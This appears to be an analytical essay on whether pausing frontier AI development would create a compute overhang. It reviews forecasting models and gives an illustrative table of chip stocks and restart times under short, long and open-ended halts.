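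Some of the numbers in the 2023 debate were far too high. One commenter expected a billion dollars to buy 64 times as much computing after three years. Epoch AI says AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a billion dollars would buy about 2.2 times as much after three years. Most of an overhang would therefore have to come from making more chips.

Firms can stockpile training data as well as chips. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies could generate this data during a pause, and that their staff would keep making models cheaper to run. Some of those savings would carry over to training, because a model that learns by trial and error spends much of its training producing answers.

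### What newer models add

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives the critics some support. It models AI systems' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete. It assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need computing power, so if computing power grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. In one illustrative slowdown, AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Under this model, a halt that stopped experiments would leave few new algorithms waiting to be used. The model excludes the possibility of AI systems speeding up their own development without more chips.

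Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes a more exact argument for the other side. Gan models the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything, and assumes that this period would last 18 months at full speed. In the model, the lab's computing power doubles every six months, whether or not the lab is training. After a year's pause, the lab could therefore repeat its original research schedule with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half.

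If the lab went back to using half, Gan's formulas imply that the 18 months of development would take about 11, so a year's pause at the start would delay the end by only about five months. The delay would be about eight months if computing grew half as fast during the pause, and the full year if it didn't grow at all. Gan takes the growth of computing as given, but the two sides disagree about that growth.

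Faster development after a pause isn't always more dangerous in this model. A year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing during it, because the lab then spends less time operating each dangerous model. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. The result assumes that moving quickly doesn't make each advance more dangerous, which people who worry about an overhang would dispute. Gan cites such worries from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Lifland and colleagues' proposals, and from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

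Extra chips can also weaken a halt while it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that both pause. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with the leader by cheating. After two years of growth in computing, it would need only 5.7 months. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so inspections would have to become stricter and more expensive. In Gan's main example, the agreement can last about 19 months. A firm that expects it to end that soon has a reason to hold its chips, but if many firms do this and keep buying more, the agreement becomes more likely to fail.

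### Three halts that each last three years

The size of any overhang depends heavily on what firms expect. In this illustration the halt always lasts three years, but firms don't know that in advance. All the figures are rough assumptions.

At the start, the world has 50 million H100-equivalents and made 30 million of them in the previous year. Frontier research uses 12 million and takes 30 per cent of new chips. One chip in twenty wears out each year, and a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing each year. Without a halt, spending on chips would also grow by 30 per cent a year, much more slowly than it has recently.

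If firms always expect the halt to end within months, the labs keep their research clusters together, rent them out by the day and take their usual share of new chips, partly because they fear a rival will restart first. Total spending stays at the previous year's level.

If firms expect a long halt and redeploying chips is legal, the labs give up all their research chips, and cloud companies use them to serve customers on one-year contracts. Customers take twice as many chips as before, so factories make 30 million H100-equivalents in the first year. Spending then stays at that lower level.

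**An open-ended halt with redeployment banned.** The law forbids firms to use research chips for anything else or to open new capacity for customers. Spending on chips falls by 80 per cent, and most of what remains goes on replacements. A dollar buys only 10 per cent more computing each year because chip makers cut their research. Owners scrap a quarter of the idle chips each year to save rent.

| After three years | No halt | Short halt expected | Long halt, redeployment legal | Open-ended halt, redeployment banned |
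|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, in millions of H100-equivalents | 315 | 192 | 158 | 58 |
| Chips ready for frontier research, in millions | 92 | 55 | None | 5 |
| Who controls the former research chips | Labs | Labs | Cloud companies and their customers | Building owners, lenders and a few labs |
| Time to restart large training runs | – | About 1 month | About 9 months | About 18 months |

The restart times are guesses rather than results. In the long halt, a typical customer contract has six months left to run, and reconnecting the chips for training takes another three months. In the open-ended halt, labs must also rehire researchers and get old machines working again. Any licences the government requires would lengthen all three restart times.

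No version of the halt leaves more chips than uninterrupted development would have. But in the short-halt case, research capacity rises from 12 million to 55 million chips within a month, an increase that would have taken about two years without a halt. In the long-halt case, labs that regained a quarter of the world's stock would have 39 million after nine months, or about a year and a half of normal growth. After the open-ended halt, labs would start with less than half their previous capacity.

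The short-halt case is the hardest to believe, because few firms would still expect the halt to end within months after two years of being wrong, and many would have given up their chips by then. The long-halt case depends most on customer demand. If customers took no more chips than in the year before the halt, and spending never recovered, the stock would be 77 million instead of 158 million.

A government that feared a sudden jump could limit how quickly labs expand after the halt. If research capacity could grow only at its normal pace from 12 million, the labs in the short-halt case would need about two years to bring all 55 million back into use. Firms that expected this limit would gain less from keeping spare chips for the restart, so they would rent or sell more of them to customers during the halt.
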